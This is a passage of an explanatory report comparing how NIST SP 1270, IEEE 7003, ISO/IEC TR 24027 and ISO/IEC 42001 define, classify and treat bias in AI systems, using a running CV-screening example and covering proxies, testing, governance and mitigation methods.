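# How NIST SP 1270, IEEE 7003, ISO/IEC TR 24027 and ISO/IEC 42001 Deal with Bias in AI Systems

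## What the four documents are and how binding each one is

Bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how the system treats some people or groups compared with others. For example, a program that ranks CVs and favours long, unbroken service will mark down people who stopped work to care for a relative, however well they could do the job. The employer may not have intended this and may never notice it.

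Organisations widely use four documents as guides to managing bias in AI systems. Two of them are standards that an organisation can conform to. IEEE 7003 comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers managing AI across an organisation. The other two only give advice. Special Publication (SP) 1270 comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce, and ISO/IEC TR 24027 is a 2021 report titled *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*. ISO/IEC is the joint name of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which write technical standards together.

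### Who wrote them, and when

NIST was first, releasing a draft for public comment in June 2021. *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021) draws on a review of 313 articles, books, reports and news items, and its 30 pages are written mainly for researchers and practitioners. NIST extended the comment period by five weeks, to 10 September, and asked for views from people outside the technology sector.

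ISO/IEC published TR 24027 on 5 November 2021, while NIST was still revising SP 1270. It was written by SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the two organisations' joint committee on information technology. At 39 pages, it is the shortest of the four documents. It covers techniques for measuring and treating bias in every phase from data collection to use, so it is more useful to people who build and test AI systems than to their managers. ISO/IEC charge for it, and one online shop sells it for €174 before tax. The 2021 edition is still current, and Singapore Standards' *TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026* (2026) adopts it unchanged.

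NIST published the final SP 1270 on 15 March 2022. It had grown to 86 pages and, like the draft, is free. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) is for everyone who designs, develops, deploys, evaluates or governs AI systems. Reva Schwartz was the only one of the draft's four authors who remained. Commenters had objected that nobody could discuss AI bias separately from US discrimination law, and the final version has a section on that law.

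SC 42 also wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023. ISO sells the standard, which is a little over 50 pages long. It is for any organisation, of any size, that provides or uses products or services with AI in them. National bodies often adopt such standards as their own. India adopted this one in July 2024 as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), with identical text.

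IEEE 7003 is the newest of the four documents. IEEE's board approved it on 11 December 2024 and IEEE published it on 24 January 2025 (IEEE, 2025), so its full designation, IEEE 7003-2024, carries the earlier year. The work took seven years, according to *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a notice from Horizon, the research institute where Ansgar Koene, the working group's former chair, had been a fellow. The 59-page standard is for people and organisations that create what IEEE calls autonomous intelligent systems, which include AI. IEEE provides it for free, although one reseller lists it at $108.

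### Four kinds of publication

SP 1270 is a research publication that reviews the field, describes the problem and offers what it calls preliminary guidance. As the "towards" in its title indicates, it is a step towards a standard. FedScoop, a news site on US government technology, quoted Schwartz as saying that the team would keep looking for practices that "can eventually become a standard".

TR 24027 is a Technical Report, a type of document ISO uses to provide information. An International Standard gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity. A Technical Specification falls between the two and covers work that is still under technical development or on which ISO members cannot yet agree. TS 12791 (ISO/IEC, 2024), a later document on treating unwanted bias in classification and regression tasks, is a Technical Specification.

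IEEE 7003 is a process standard that applies to one system at a time. It sets out steps for the people who create a system and a way to document those steps. According to IEEE, the purpose is to let creators show that they used best practices to avoid "unwanted differential impact" on the people concerned. When the standard appeared, Koene made the stronger claim that it would show that algorithms are "developed and applied without issues of negative bias". A record of good process cannot show that, because a system could still turn out biased after its creators had followed all of these practices.

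ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and reviews that an organisation uses to set and pursue objectives. Standards of this type already exist for quality, safety, security and privacy, and they share a clause structure so that a company can use several together.

IEEE 7003 is a standard for a system, while ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation. Under IEEE 7003, the CV program's developers would record why they rewarded unbroken service and whom that choice could hurt. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company would maintain a general process for identifying and treating risks, and apply it to the CV program among other systems. The company also decides which of its activities the management system covers. In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued, that scope can be as narrow as one part of an organisation,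 so a customer who sees a certificate has good reason to ask what it covers.

### Shall, should, may and can

In a standard, the verb shows how binding a sentence is. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. The Linux Foundation's *Definitions* reproduces these meanings from the ISO/IEC drafting rules, and IEEE's usage is much the same. *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, a chapter of IEEE's style manual, uses "shall" for requirements that users have to follow strictly "in order to conform to the standard". A company that never claims conformance can therefore ignore these requirements.

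ISO/IEC 42001 combines a requirement and an option in its clause on impact assessment (a documented study of how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society). To conform, an organisation must document the result ("shall"), but making it available to interested parties, where appropriate, is optional ("can").

TR 24027 typically gives advice using "can". For example, it says that organisations "can consider the risk of unwanted bias in datasets and algorithms". An organisation that doesn't consider this risk has not breached anything. SP 1270 often uses "should", for instance when it says that developers should periodically check how complete their search for biases has been. But organisations cannot claim conformance to SP 1270, and "should" has its ordinary English meaning there.

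Drafters do not always choose verbs as carefully as the rules require. KAN (2015), a German commission on occupational safety in standards, warns that a poor choice creates unintended room for interpretation and leaves users uncertain.

Standards also distinguish normative text, which sets out what users are to follow, from informative text, which only explains. In ISO/IEC 42001, the body, Annex A and Annex B are normative, while Annexes C and D are informative. Annex A lists reference controls (measures that change a risk), and Annex B gives guidance on how to put them in place. Although Annex A is normative, an organisation can leave out a control if it gives its reasons in a statement of applicability, which lists the chosen controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It must still compare its own controls with the list. Annex B is less binding, since the organisation only has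 to "consider" its guidance.

### What an organisation can claim

Conformance means meeting every requirement that a standard marks with "shall". Certification is a written statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets the standard.

| Document | What it applies to | Can anyone claim conformance? | Does certification exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 1270 | AI systems and the people and institutions around them | No | No |
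| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | AI systems, especially those that aid decisions | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation that provides or uses AI | Yes | Yes, from independent certification bodies |
| IEEE 7003 | One AI system and those who create it | Yes | IEEE certifies AI products, but under separate criteria |

IEEE describes the processes in IEEE 7003 as "certification-oriented", but a mark from CertifAIEd, IEEE's certification programme for AI products, is not evidence that a product conforms to the standard. In that programme, authorised experts assess a product against separate ethics criteria and award the mark. IEEE (2022) issued the criteria on algorithmic bias more than two years before IEEE 7003 appeared.

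Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is also optional. An organisation can audit itself and declare that it meets the requirements, though a customer may reasonably give more weight to an independent audit.

All four documents are voluntary. SP 1270 is the most explicit about this, stating that it does not have "the force or effect of law" and creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence. A standard becomes binding when a contract or a law requires it. For example, a hospital could make ISO/IEC 42001 certification a condition of buying diagnostic software, and the contract would then oblige the supplier to be certified. Existing law applies in any case, so an employer whose CV-screening program discriminates unlawfully is legally responsible whichever guide the employer followed.

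### Bias, protected attributes, proxies and the life cycle

ISO/IEC define bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. "Treatment" includes perception, representation and prediction as well as decisions. Bias in this sense need not involve harm or even error. Software that sorts galaxies into types is biased because it has to treat one type differently from another.

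IEEE 7003 also treats bias as neutral, so both documents use the term "unwanted bias" for bias that the system's purpose does not call for or that can harm people. IEEE's *The Bias Against Bias* gives the example of a business that must distinguish customers who can pay from those who cannot. The system is meant to have that bias, but a bias by gender or race would be a serious fault. Koene suggests that a difference in outputs is probably unwanted if it does not come from differences in the input that matter for the task. This test is useful, but somebody still has to decide what matters for the task, and the employer with the CV program might say in good faith that unbroken service does.

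SP 1270 has no single definition of bias. It starts with the statistical meaning, a systematic distortion, as opposed to random error, which averages out. It then turns to US law, where courts recognise two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that appears neutral disproportionately harms a group with such a characteristic.

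A system can be biased in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a lender's model that predicts defaults accurately has little statistical bias. By the ISO/IEC definition, it is still biased against people who are unlikely to repay, which is what the lender wants. If most of the people it refuses belong to one ethnic group, a US court may also have to consider disparate impact.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that the law protects where the AI system is used. The list therefore varies by country and sometimes by activity. In US employment law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and a separate statute covers disability.

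Deleting protected attributes from the data does not remove the problem, because other data can reveal them. Data that correlates with a protected attribute and stands in for it is called a proxy. Postcode is the usual example, because people of one ethnicity often live in the same districts. The 2021 draft by Schwartz and colleagues gives browsing history as another source from which a system can infer attributes its developers left out. In the CV case, a gap in employment is a proxy for sex if most people who return to work after caring for someone are women.

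The draft also uses "proxy" in a second sense, to mean a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly. A developer who wants to predict "employment suitability" may use previous pay or distance from the workplace instead. Distance from the workplace can be a proxy in both senses, because it is a rough measure of suitability and may also disadvantage applicants from particular neighbourhoods.

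The AI life cycle is the series of stages a system goes through from first idea to use. NIST SP 1270 divides it into pre-design, design and development, deployment, and test and evaluation. ISO/IEC TR 24027 uses similar stages with different names (inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment). With the CV program, someone decides before any design work what a good candidate looks like. Developers turn that into a score that rewards unbroken employment, testers may or may not check how the program ranks people returning to work after caring for someone, and recruiters then decide how far to trust the ranking. The stages repeat because a fix can introduce new bias, so ISO/IEC TR 24027 advises checking the outcomes again after each attempt to reduce bias and retrain the system.

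## NIST SP 1270: bias comes from institutions and people as well as data

In SP 1270, Schwartz and colleagues argue that most people who try to reduce AI bias look too narrowly, checking whether the data represents the population and whether the algorithm treats groups fairly. SP 1270 describes this work as vital, but it cannot remove harm that starts in an institution's practices or in how people use a system's output. When NIST released the document, it illustrated the point with an iceberg, with technical biases above the water and human and systemic biases below.

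### Accurate systems can still do harm

The best evidence for this view in SP 1270 is a field test of an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The campaign was a response to the shortage of women in these fields, yet over 20% more men than women saw the advertisement. The gap was largest between the ages of 25 and 54. Women make more household purchases, so advertisers pay more to reach them. The placement algorithm kept costs down by showing the advertisement to more men, a bias that inspecting the code alone would not have revealed.

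Another example comes from health care, where some programs use a patient's past medical costs to predict how much care the patient will need. The cost records may be accurate, but people with poor access to care have low costs no matter how ill they are. As a result, these programs severely underestimate the needs of African Americans, among others.

Both problems have technical remedies. An engineer could make the algorithm show the advertisement equally to men and women, or predict need from something better than cost. But someone has to understand the advertising market or the health system before anyone can know what to correct. Even with a corrected program, some patients would still have poor access to care.

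NIST SP 1270 uses the term "techno-solutionism" for the belief that the right code can solve any problem. It takes a socio-technical approach instead, which treats an AI system as part of the organisation and society around it. This approach allows a team to conclude that it should not build the system.

### Systemic, statistical and human bias

SP 1270 divides bias into three categories according to where it comes from.

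**Systemic bias** occurs when the rules and habits of institutions favour some social groups over others. It can happen without anyone being prejudiced, if most people follow existing rules. Institutional racism and sexism are the usual examples. Another is a building or service whose designers did not consider disabled people.

**Statistical and computational bias** arises when a sample does not represent the population, or when developers process data badly or choose a model that is too simple. For example, the Gender Shades project found that facial recognition systems performed poorly on combinations of gender and skin type that were missing from their training data.

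**Human bias** is systematic error in people's thinking, often caused by mental shortcuts. A recruiter may notice only the evidence that supports a first impression, or trust a program's score too readily. Groups have biases too. A development team may persist with a harmful project because of how much it has already spent. Telling people about their biases does not reliably help, since most of these biases are unconscious.

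These categories of bias can compound one another. Suppose an employer has always promoted people with long, unbroken service. That is a systemic bias against people who stop work to care for relatives. The records used to train the employer's CV-ranking program then contain few examples of successful employees with career gaps. Recruiters trust the resulting ranking because it looks objective. Adding more CVs with gaps to the training data would address only the second problem, and the employer's future records would still reflect its promotion rules.

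Using a system can also make bias worse. For instance, non-native English speakers are less likely to use a voice assistant. If its developers retrain it on recordings from its most frequent users, they will have little data on the people it already serves badly.

NIST SP 1270 sorts about fifty named biases into the three categories, but it classes only three (historical, societal and institutional bias) as systemic. The systemic category is central to the document's argument, yet it is by far the least developed.

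### How this differs from the ISO/IEC and IEEE definition

SP 1270 quotes a definition of bias from ISO's vocabulary of statistics: "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". It treats this definition as too narrow to cover all the risks of AI, partly because the definition requires a true value to compare with, which often doesn't exist.

The 2021 draft by Schwartz and colleagues describes a real program, GRADE, which evaluated applicants for PhD places. Nobody had a true measure of which applicants were a "good fit", so the developers built a substitute from earlier admissions. The program therefore learned to predict what admissions officers had decided rather than how good a student is. If such a program matched those decisions perfectly, it would have no statistical bias when measured against its training data, but it would reproduce every prejudice in the decisions.

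ISO/IEC TR 24027 and IEEE 7003 avoid this difficulty by defining bias as a systematic difference in treatment. A tester can compare how a program treats men and women without knowing who deserved a place. The comparison doesn't show what caused a difference, but NIST's categories can help the tester look for the cause. If a program ranks women lower, the tester can ask whether the reason is the employer's promotion rules, a poor sample or the judgement of the people who labelled the data.

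Comparing groups can also miss harm to individuals. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may be liable if a test "screens out" one person because of a disability, even if disabled applicants as a group score well. For example, a timed video interview might screen out a deaf applicant. SP 1270 warns that closing the gap between groups does not necessarily prevent such cases.

### Datasets: who is counted?

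Developers often start with whatever data they can get and then adapt their question to it. People who answer online questionnaires or post on social media do not represent everyone, but developers use their data to train systems for the general public. Datasets consistently underrepresent women, disabled people and indigenous people. Cleaning the data by deleting incomplete records can make this worse, because records about marginalised groups may have more gaps.

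Turning language into numbers also removes context. Many language systems represent words as lists of numbers that can be added and subtracted. Subtracting "father" from "doctor" and adding "mother" may give "nurse". This could come from a stereotype about professions or from the verb "to nurse", which is closely associated with mothers, and it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone.

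SP 1270's main recommendation on data is that developers ask whether a suitable dataset exists for the task. If one does, they should check whether some groups or outcomes have far fewer examples than others, and rebalance the dataset if necessary. They should also look for Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole dataset disappears or reverses within subgroups. For example, a company could hire a smaller share of female applicants than male applicants overall but a larger share in every department, if most women applied to departments with few vacancies.

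SP 1270 describes these checks as necessary but not sufficient. It says developers should also study the setting in which people will use the system, and document the system's limits and the points at which human judgement affected the data. They should be cautious about using a system for a task it was not designed for, especially when the stakes are high. This advice is sound, but SP 1270 does not specify how much study is enough or how unbalanced a dataset can be before a team should reject it.

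### Testing and evaluation: how do we know what is right?

Test results can mislead even when a right answer exists. Laboratory conditions may be easier than those in real use, or a team may try so many versions of a model that one scores well by chance.

Some systems have no sound basis. The German broadcaster BR24 examined a program that was supposed to assess job applicants' personalities from their voice, gestures and facial expressions. Applicants scored higher if they wore glasses or had a bookshelf behind them. Better-balanced data would not fix this, because a bookshelf is not evidence of personality. In cases like this, SP 1270 recommends rejecting the system rather than trying to remove its bias.

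For systems worth keeping, the advice is more specific:

- Don't choose a model on accuracy alone, because the most accurate one may not be the least harmful.
- Report performance separately for different groups.
- Have experts in the subject design tests that resemble real use.
- Use few input variables, each with a logical connection to what the system predicts. This reduces the risk that one of them is a proxy for a protected attribute.
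- Retest the model on updated data, with developers and the organisation using the system working together.

Developers can try to reduce bias by changing the data before training, the algorithm during training or the outputs afterwards. Most of these methods need information about people's race, sex or other characteristics. That creates a legal risk in US lending and employment, where a correction that treats people differently by race or sex may count as disparate treatment. Practitioners in these fields more often change the input variables or the model's settings. Developers must also choose a fairness metric that suits the context, since some metrics conflict.

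SP 1270 separates two kinds of uncertainty that testers should consider. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more representative data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is in the data itself, for instance when it is unclear which label an example should have. Large language models have a lot of both, partly because developers train them on huge amounts of unchecked text from the web. SP 1270, published in 2022, describes measuring fairness in systems that produce free text, audio or video as an unsolved challenge. Its advice on testing suits a program that ranks CVs better than one that writes a reference for an applicant.

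### Human factors: who makes the decisions?

NIST SP 1270 argues that people who review a system's output seldom catch its mistakes without strong support from their organisation. Many organisations nonetheless assume that their reviewers will catch them, and laws and official guidance often make the same assumption.

Reviewers usually had no part in designing the system. A doctor, for example, knows medicine but may not know when a diagnostic program is likely to fail. Some experts rely on a score because it relieves them of a difficult judgement. Others follow the program only when it agrees with their own stereotypes, which then look like objective findings. Developers, in turn, may assume that the experts' methods are better tested than they are.

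Reviewers do sometimes notice problems. The 2021 draft describes US universities where staff who received predicted risk scores for students warned of racial bias. In interviews, admissions officials said they doubted the scores and did not understand how the program calculated them. The study had few participants, but it suggests that reviewers can be useful when they have reason to distrust a system and an opportunity to object.

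SP 1270 recommends building teams with varied backgrounds and expertise, because developers from similar backgrounds tend to make similar misjudgements. An exercise at Twitter showed that image-filtering software disfavoured memes in non-Latin scripts and people with white hair. SP 1270 also advises organisations to carry out impact assessments and to consult affected people before deciding to build a system.

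SP 1270 recommends that teams follow an existing ISO method called human-centred design. The team first establishes who will use the system, for what tasks and in what surroundings. It then sets requirements, produces a design and evaluates it with users, repeating steps where necessary. Documents that describe a dataset or model can help prevent unintended uses. Warnings about possible bias sometimes backfire, though, and SP 1270 does not explain when. It also does not explain how to combine a person and a program so that the person corrects the program's bias. NIST planned to develop guidance on that later.

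### Governance: who is responsible?

Much of SP 1270's governance advice comes from banking, which has long had rules for managing the risks of financial models. The central idea is "effective challenge", which means that experts with the authority to change a system must question the important decisions in its design. For the CV program, someone outside the development team would ask why unbroken service earns a higher score, and could require a change.

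Banks often divide the work between "three lines of defence": one team develops the model, another manages its risks and a third audits it. SP 1270 acknowledges that small organisations may find this impractical but can still encourage staff to question decisions. Whatever the structure, developers should not be the only people who assess their system's impact, because they have an interest in a favourable result.

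Accountability starts with naming a person or team responsible for managing bias, such as the chief model risk officer that large US lenders often have. But one person cannot do this alone, so every team that trains or deploys the system should share the responsibility. SP 1270 also suggests linking pay and promotion to this work, because otherwise developers may be rewarded more for releasing a product quickly than for testing it properly.

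Written policies should cover matters such as the use of sensitive data, testing methods, legal review, how often to audit and what to do when something goes wrong. Standard templates help because a reviewer can often tell from a blank section that someone has skipped a step. The templates can also include contact details for the people who did the work. SP 1270 also recommends that organisations monitor systems for bias after release and share information about incidents.

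Since no organisation can eliminate bias, SP 1270 advises risk tiering, which means grouping systems by risk and spending most effort where bias could do the most harm. For example, a program that rejects job applicants would receive more attention than one that suggests meeting times. SP 1270 also advises managers to expect some failures and prepare for them.

People affected by a system need recourse, meaning a way to report errors and challenge decisions. US credit law provides a model by requiring lenders to notify people they refuse credit. Organisations can also let customers deal with a human instead. An appeal is only useful if the organisation can explain the decision, so a system that nobody can interpret makes recourse difficult. Appeals also help developers find errors early.

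Bank supervisors still use several of these ideas. The OCC (2026), a US banking regulator, has a framework for bank examiners that includes independent challenge, accountability and risk tiers for banks' use of AI.

### What changed after the 2021 draft

The draft organised bias by stage of the life cycle and included systemic bias only as an entry in its alphabetical glossary. The final version made systemic bias one of the three main categories. It also added testing and evaluation as a fourth stage that continues throughout the others, and gave governance its own section.

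The final version defines some terms more broadly than the draft. The draft introduced bias with ISO's statistical definition, and the final version explains why that definition is insufficient. The draft used "historical bias" for bias that arose when developers trained a model on past decisions that might be biased, while the final version uses it for any long-standing bias in society.

Schwartz told NIST that the main difference from the draft was the new emphasis on the social context in which people use AI, and that a wide range of commenters had stressed this point. Except for the new section on discrimination law, how far commenters caused the other changes is less clear, because the draft already called for studying AI within the social system around it.

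### From SP 1270 to the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST used the same approach in *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide to AI risks of every kind. The framework describes AI systems as socio-technical, and trustworthy ones as, among other things, "fair with their harmful biases managed". Its section on fairness repeats SP 1270's three categories of bias but changes "human" to "human-cognitive".

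The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations consider bias in the same process as many other risks, including those to safety, security and privacy. In July 2024 NIST added a profile on the risks of generative AI, listed on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

NIST is now revising the framework because the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan presents this as a way to protect free speech. It also calls for the government to buy AI that reflects "truth rather than social engineering agendas".

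In March, a presentation by NIST (2026) still listed the removal as a task. In August 2026, the agency's online *AI Risk Management Framework* resource still described the new version as in progress. The 2023 text, including its language on harmful bias, remained available.

The Action Plan's instruction does not mention bias or fairness, so NIST could carry it out and still keep the three categories and the aim of managing harmful bias. NIST could also interpret the instruction more broadly and cut passages on systemic discrimination, since these overlap with the subject of diversity and inclusion.

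An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. By 30 September, NIST's main page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*, but it still linked to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The renaming did not change the guidance on bias.

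The Action Plan's instruction applies to the framework, not to SP 1270, which has a subsection on diversity, equity and inclusion. In May 2026, NIST's record for SP 1270 (Schwartz et al.) had no withdrawal notice, and NIST advised readers there to use it with the agency's other AI publications, so it appears to be current.

Further work on SP 1270 seems to have stalled, however. In 2022, SP 1270 said that NIST would develop formal guidance on bias and hold public workshops. NIST's page on harmful bias, *AI Research* (2020), last updated in February 2025, still describes SP 1270 as a "first step" and lists no successor.

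### No test to pass or fail

SP 1270 gives organisations more places to look for bias, but no way to show that they have looked well enough. It says that a system should stay "within pre-specified limits" before release, but doesn't set the limits or explain how to choose them. It also tells organisations to repeat impact assessments at "some reasonable cadence", which could mean every month or every three years. One employer might remove the CV program's reward for unbroken service and another might keep it, and both could reasonably say that they had followed SP 1270.

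An auditor could easily check whether an organization follows some of the advice, such as naming a person responsible for bias, reporting test results by group and letting applicants appeal. Systemic bias is much harder to check. SP 1270 acknowledges that researchers are still working out how to measure social factors, so a team could discuss its institution's history at length without knowing whether it had reduced any harm.

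There is also little evidence on how well the advice works as a whole. SP 1270 draws on published research, expert discussions, a workshop and public comments. It states that its recommended practices "show promise", but it reports no trial comparing teams that used them with teams that did not.

A reasonable defence of this open-ended approach is that fairness depends on context, so a limit that suits lending may be wrong for medicine. A universal pass mark could also encourage what NIST SP 1270 calls the McNamara fallacy, the belief that numbers are worth more than other kinds of information. These are good reasons not to set one limit for every system, but weaker reasons not to require a procedure, because a standard can require each team to set its own limit, justify it and record whether the system met it.

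## ISO/IEC TR 24027: bias can be traced to its source and treated

ISO/IEC TR 24027 is more useful than SP 1270 to an engineer who wants to know what to change in a dataset or a model, because it covers data, labels and training methods at length and institutions only briefly. ISO/IEC TR 24027 calls a system free of unwanted bias "a challenging goal", but maintains that developers can find and treat unwanted bias.

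### Bias can be fair, and an unbiased rule can be unfair

A program that sorts things cannot work without bias as ISO/IEC TR 24027 defines it. The report therefore uses "bias" for a system's inputs and components, meaning its data, design and training, and "fairness" and "unfairness" for the system's outcomes and their effect on society. An engineer can measure whether a dataset contains fewer women than men, but reasonable people may disagree about whether the resulting decisions are fair.

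Two hiring examples show that bias and unfairness are different. A university prefers people with relevant qualifications, so they make up a far larger share of its hires than of the population. That policy is biased, but ISO/IEC consider it fair as long as the choice of qualifications does not discriminate against particular demographic groups. A policy of rejecting every candidate is unbiased, because it makes no distinctions, yet qualified people would see it as unfair. The condition in the first example raises the same difficulty as Koene's test, because somebody has to decide which qualifications are relevant.

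Bias can make an outcome fairer. For example, a hiring system might favour one gender to make up for that gender's historical underrepresentation in the training data. ISO/IEC TR 24027 lists this as a positive effect of bias, although the correction could be unlawful in some countries. Its example of a neutral effect is a self-driving car that mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants. The mistake does no harm if the car avoids both equally well.

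ISO/IEC describe fairness loosely, as treatment that respects "established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. They don't define it formally because ideas of fairness differ between cultures, generations, places and political opinions. Even within one institution, an admissions officer may want a program to spread scholarships across regions, while a professor wants one for a promising student in a particular field. Sometimes no design can satisfy both, so ISO/IEC advise organisations to be open about their priorities. Instead of a formal definition, they list common kinds of unfairness, such as withholding opportunities from some people, working less well for them, or demeaning them.

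This is sensible for a document used in many countries, but a team that has found a difference between groups gets little help in deciding whether the difference is unfair. In its part on measurement, TR 24027 also conflates being fair with being unbiased when it describes a system with small enough differences between groups as "sufficiently fair (or 'unbiased')".

### Three groups of sources

ISO/IEC TR 24027 sorts the sources of unwanted bias into human cognitive bias, data bias and engineering decisions. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, counts 23 types of bias in the report, which he edited.

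Human cognitive bias covers much the same errors of judgement as NIST's human category, but also includes societal bias, which many people share and organisations can build into their policies. Data bias consists of data properties that make a system work better for some groups than others. Engineering decisions include the choice of input variables, algorithm and settings.

NIST SP 1270 makes systemic bias one of its three main categories, but ISO/IEC TR 24027 treats it as a form of societal bias, within its group of human biases, and gives it three short paragraphs. This classification is awkward because an institution's rules can keep favouring some people long after the staff who wrote them have left.

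The groups matter mainly because one kind of bias can cause another. For example, a model that turns words into numbers can amplify the stereotypes in its training text. If an engineer then feeds those numbers into a second model, the bias has passed from society into data and then into an engineering decision. A team that examined only the second model would probably miss the origin. Developers' expectations can also distort data, for instance when they label examples in a way that supports what they already believe. ISO/IEC TR 24027 notes that the chain can also start without a person, as when a faulty sensor produces extreme readings that bias a model.

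### How bias gets in

A label is the answer that developers give a model for each training example. Often nobody knows the true answer, so developers use a proxy. ISO/IEC TR 24027 gives the example of predicting whether a prisoner will commit another crime if released on parole. The available records show only whom the police arrested or the courts convicted, and attitudes to ethnicity, poverty and earlier arrests influence those decisions.

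Suppose 100 people from each of two groups leave prison, and 30 in each group reoffend. If the police arrest 24 of the 30 in one group and 12 in the other, a model trained on arrests will learn that the first group is twice as risky. Random errors in a proxy such as arrests may do little damage, but these errors consistently make the first group look riskier than the second. The data also cannot show whether prisoners who were never released would have reoffended.

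Engineers can also introduce bias when they design features, the measurable properties that a model uses as inputs. An engineer who sorts people into "short", "average" and "tall" may choose boundaries that put most women in the lower two categories and most men in the upper two. Replacing height and weight with body mass index can be unfair to weightlifters, whose weight is largely muscle.

A feature may also be more informative about one group than about another, a source of bias that ISO/IEC TR 24027 calls "informativeness". In the CV program, years of unbroken service might predict performance fairly well among people who have never taken a long break, but hardly at all among people who stopped work to care for someone. For carers, earlier achievements could be a better guide. A model that has only years of unbroken service to go on will make more mistakes about carers, even if the dataset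 includes plenty of them, and adding more data of the same kind will not fix this.

Finally, a model can make an existing imbalance worse. ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes a dataset with 60% men and 40% women that a model represents as 80% men and 20% women. To see how this can happen, suppose a model labels the sex of the people in 100 photographs, 60 of men and 40 of women. Half the photographs are clear, and the model correctly labels the 30 men and 20 women in them. The other 50 are too blurred to tell. Since 60% of the people in the data are men, "man" is the likelier answer for each blurred photograph, so the model labels all 50 as men. In total, it labels 80 people as men and 20 as women.

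The model gets 80 photographs right, and in all 20 of its mistakes it labels a woman as a man. If it instead guessed "woman" for a random 40% of the blurred photographs, it would get only about 76 right, so a developer who looked at accuracy alone would prefer its current method.

### Data and labels

Under ISO/IEC TR 24027, treatment begins at the inception stage, before anyone builds a model. The team can check how each data source was collected and whether it is complete, accurate, up to date and consistent. It can also aim for the same ratio of positive to negative examples in every group. For the CV program, that would mean a similar ratio of successful to unsuccessful employees among those with career gaps and those without.

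The next stage is design and development, which includes labelling. Companies often pay many online workers to label data, and those workers' errors and prejudices end up in the model. ISO/IEC suggest finding out who the workers are and whether they earn more for quality or for speed. Developers can also give clear instructions, ask workers which tasks confuse them, and mix in test questions with known answers.

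If a group has too few examples in the data, developers can give each one more weight in training, repeat examples or create artificial ones. These methods work best when the existing examples are sound. If the employer's records undervalue people with career gaps, giving those records more weight will strengthen the error.

### Why deleting protected attributes fails

Deleting sex, ethnicity and age from the data often leaves the bias in place because other data can act as proxies for them. Besides postcodes, ISO/IEC TR 24027 lists titles such as "Ms", which reveal an applicant's sex, and occupations, which may suggest it. The university someone attended may correlate with race, and taste in music may correlate with age.

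Suppose that past recruiters preferred men and that developers train a model to match their decisions. If the developers delete the column for sex, the preference is still in the labels. Any remaining feature that differs between men and women can help the model reproduce that preference, even if the model never identifies anyone's sex. Deleting every such feature is seldom practical, since some of them, such as occupation, are also relevant to the job.

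Deletion also makes bias harder to detect, because a tester who doesn't know which applicants are women cannot compare their results with men's. TR 24027 therefore suggests that testers can restore demographic data that developers left out. Testers can also ask why a proxy exists and whether the system could do its job without it. Deletion is sometimes enough, but only tests can show that. In a hypothetical loan example in TR 24027, a model passes its fairness tests after developers remove the sensitive factors.

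### Changing the model or its decisions

Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its prediction error. Developers can add a penalty for differences between groups, so that training minimises

error + λ × gap between groups

where λ is a number that the developers choose. At zero, the gap has no influence. The larger λ is, the more accuracy the model may give up to close the gap. ISO/IEC include this method, which they call a joint loss function, but give no advice on how large the penalty should be.

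Another option is to train a separate model for each group, which suits cases where different features are informative about different groups. A small group may not have enough data to train its own model, but transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned from other data, can help.

Adversarial training uses two models. In the CV case, the first would score applicants, and the second, called the adversary, would predict each applicant's sex from the score. Each round of training adjusts the first model to do its own task better while giving the adversary less useful information. If this works perfectly, the scores contain no information about sex, so men and women have the same spread of scores, which may or may not be what the developers want. The developers also need to know applicants' sex to train the adversary.

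Developers can also leave the model unchanged and adjust how they use its scores. Suppose the CV program wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants who have been carers and 10% of other suitable applicants. A lower pass mark for carers could close that gap. TR 24027 describes such group-specific thresholds as a way to equalise error rates. They are easy to add to a finished system, but they openly apply different rules to different people. If the groups are defined by race or sex, the thresholds carry the legal risk that SP 1270 describes in US lending and employment.

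ISO/IEC give most of these methods only a sentence or two and do not compare how well they work.

### Internal and external validity testing

Before release, ISO/IEC TR 24027 suggests testing the model on data from a different source than the training data, and having a separate team do the testing. Like NIST SP 1270, it suggests looking at results separately for each group. Testers can also check combinations of groups, because a system may treat women and men alike, and ethnic groups alike, but still disadvantage women of one ethnicity.

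Internal validity testing examines how each input correlates with the system's outputs. A tester could see how far the CV program's score falls as a career gap gets longer, and decide whether the drop is acceptable. This only works for information the system receives, so if the program has no data on sex, an internal test cannot directly show a bias against women.

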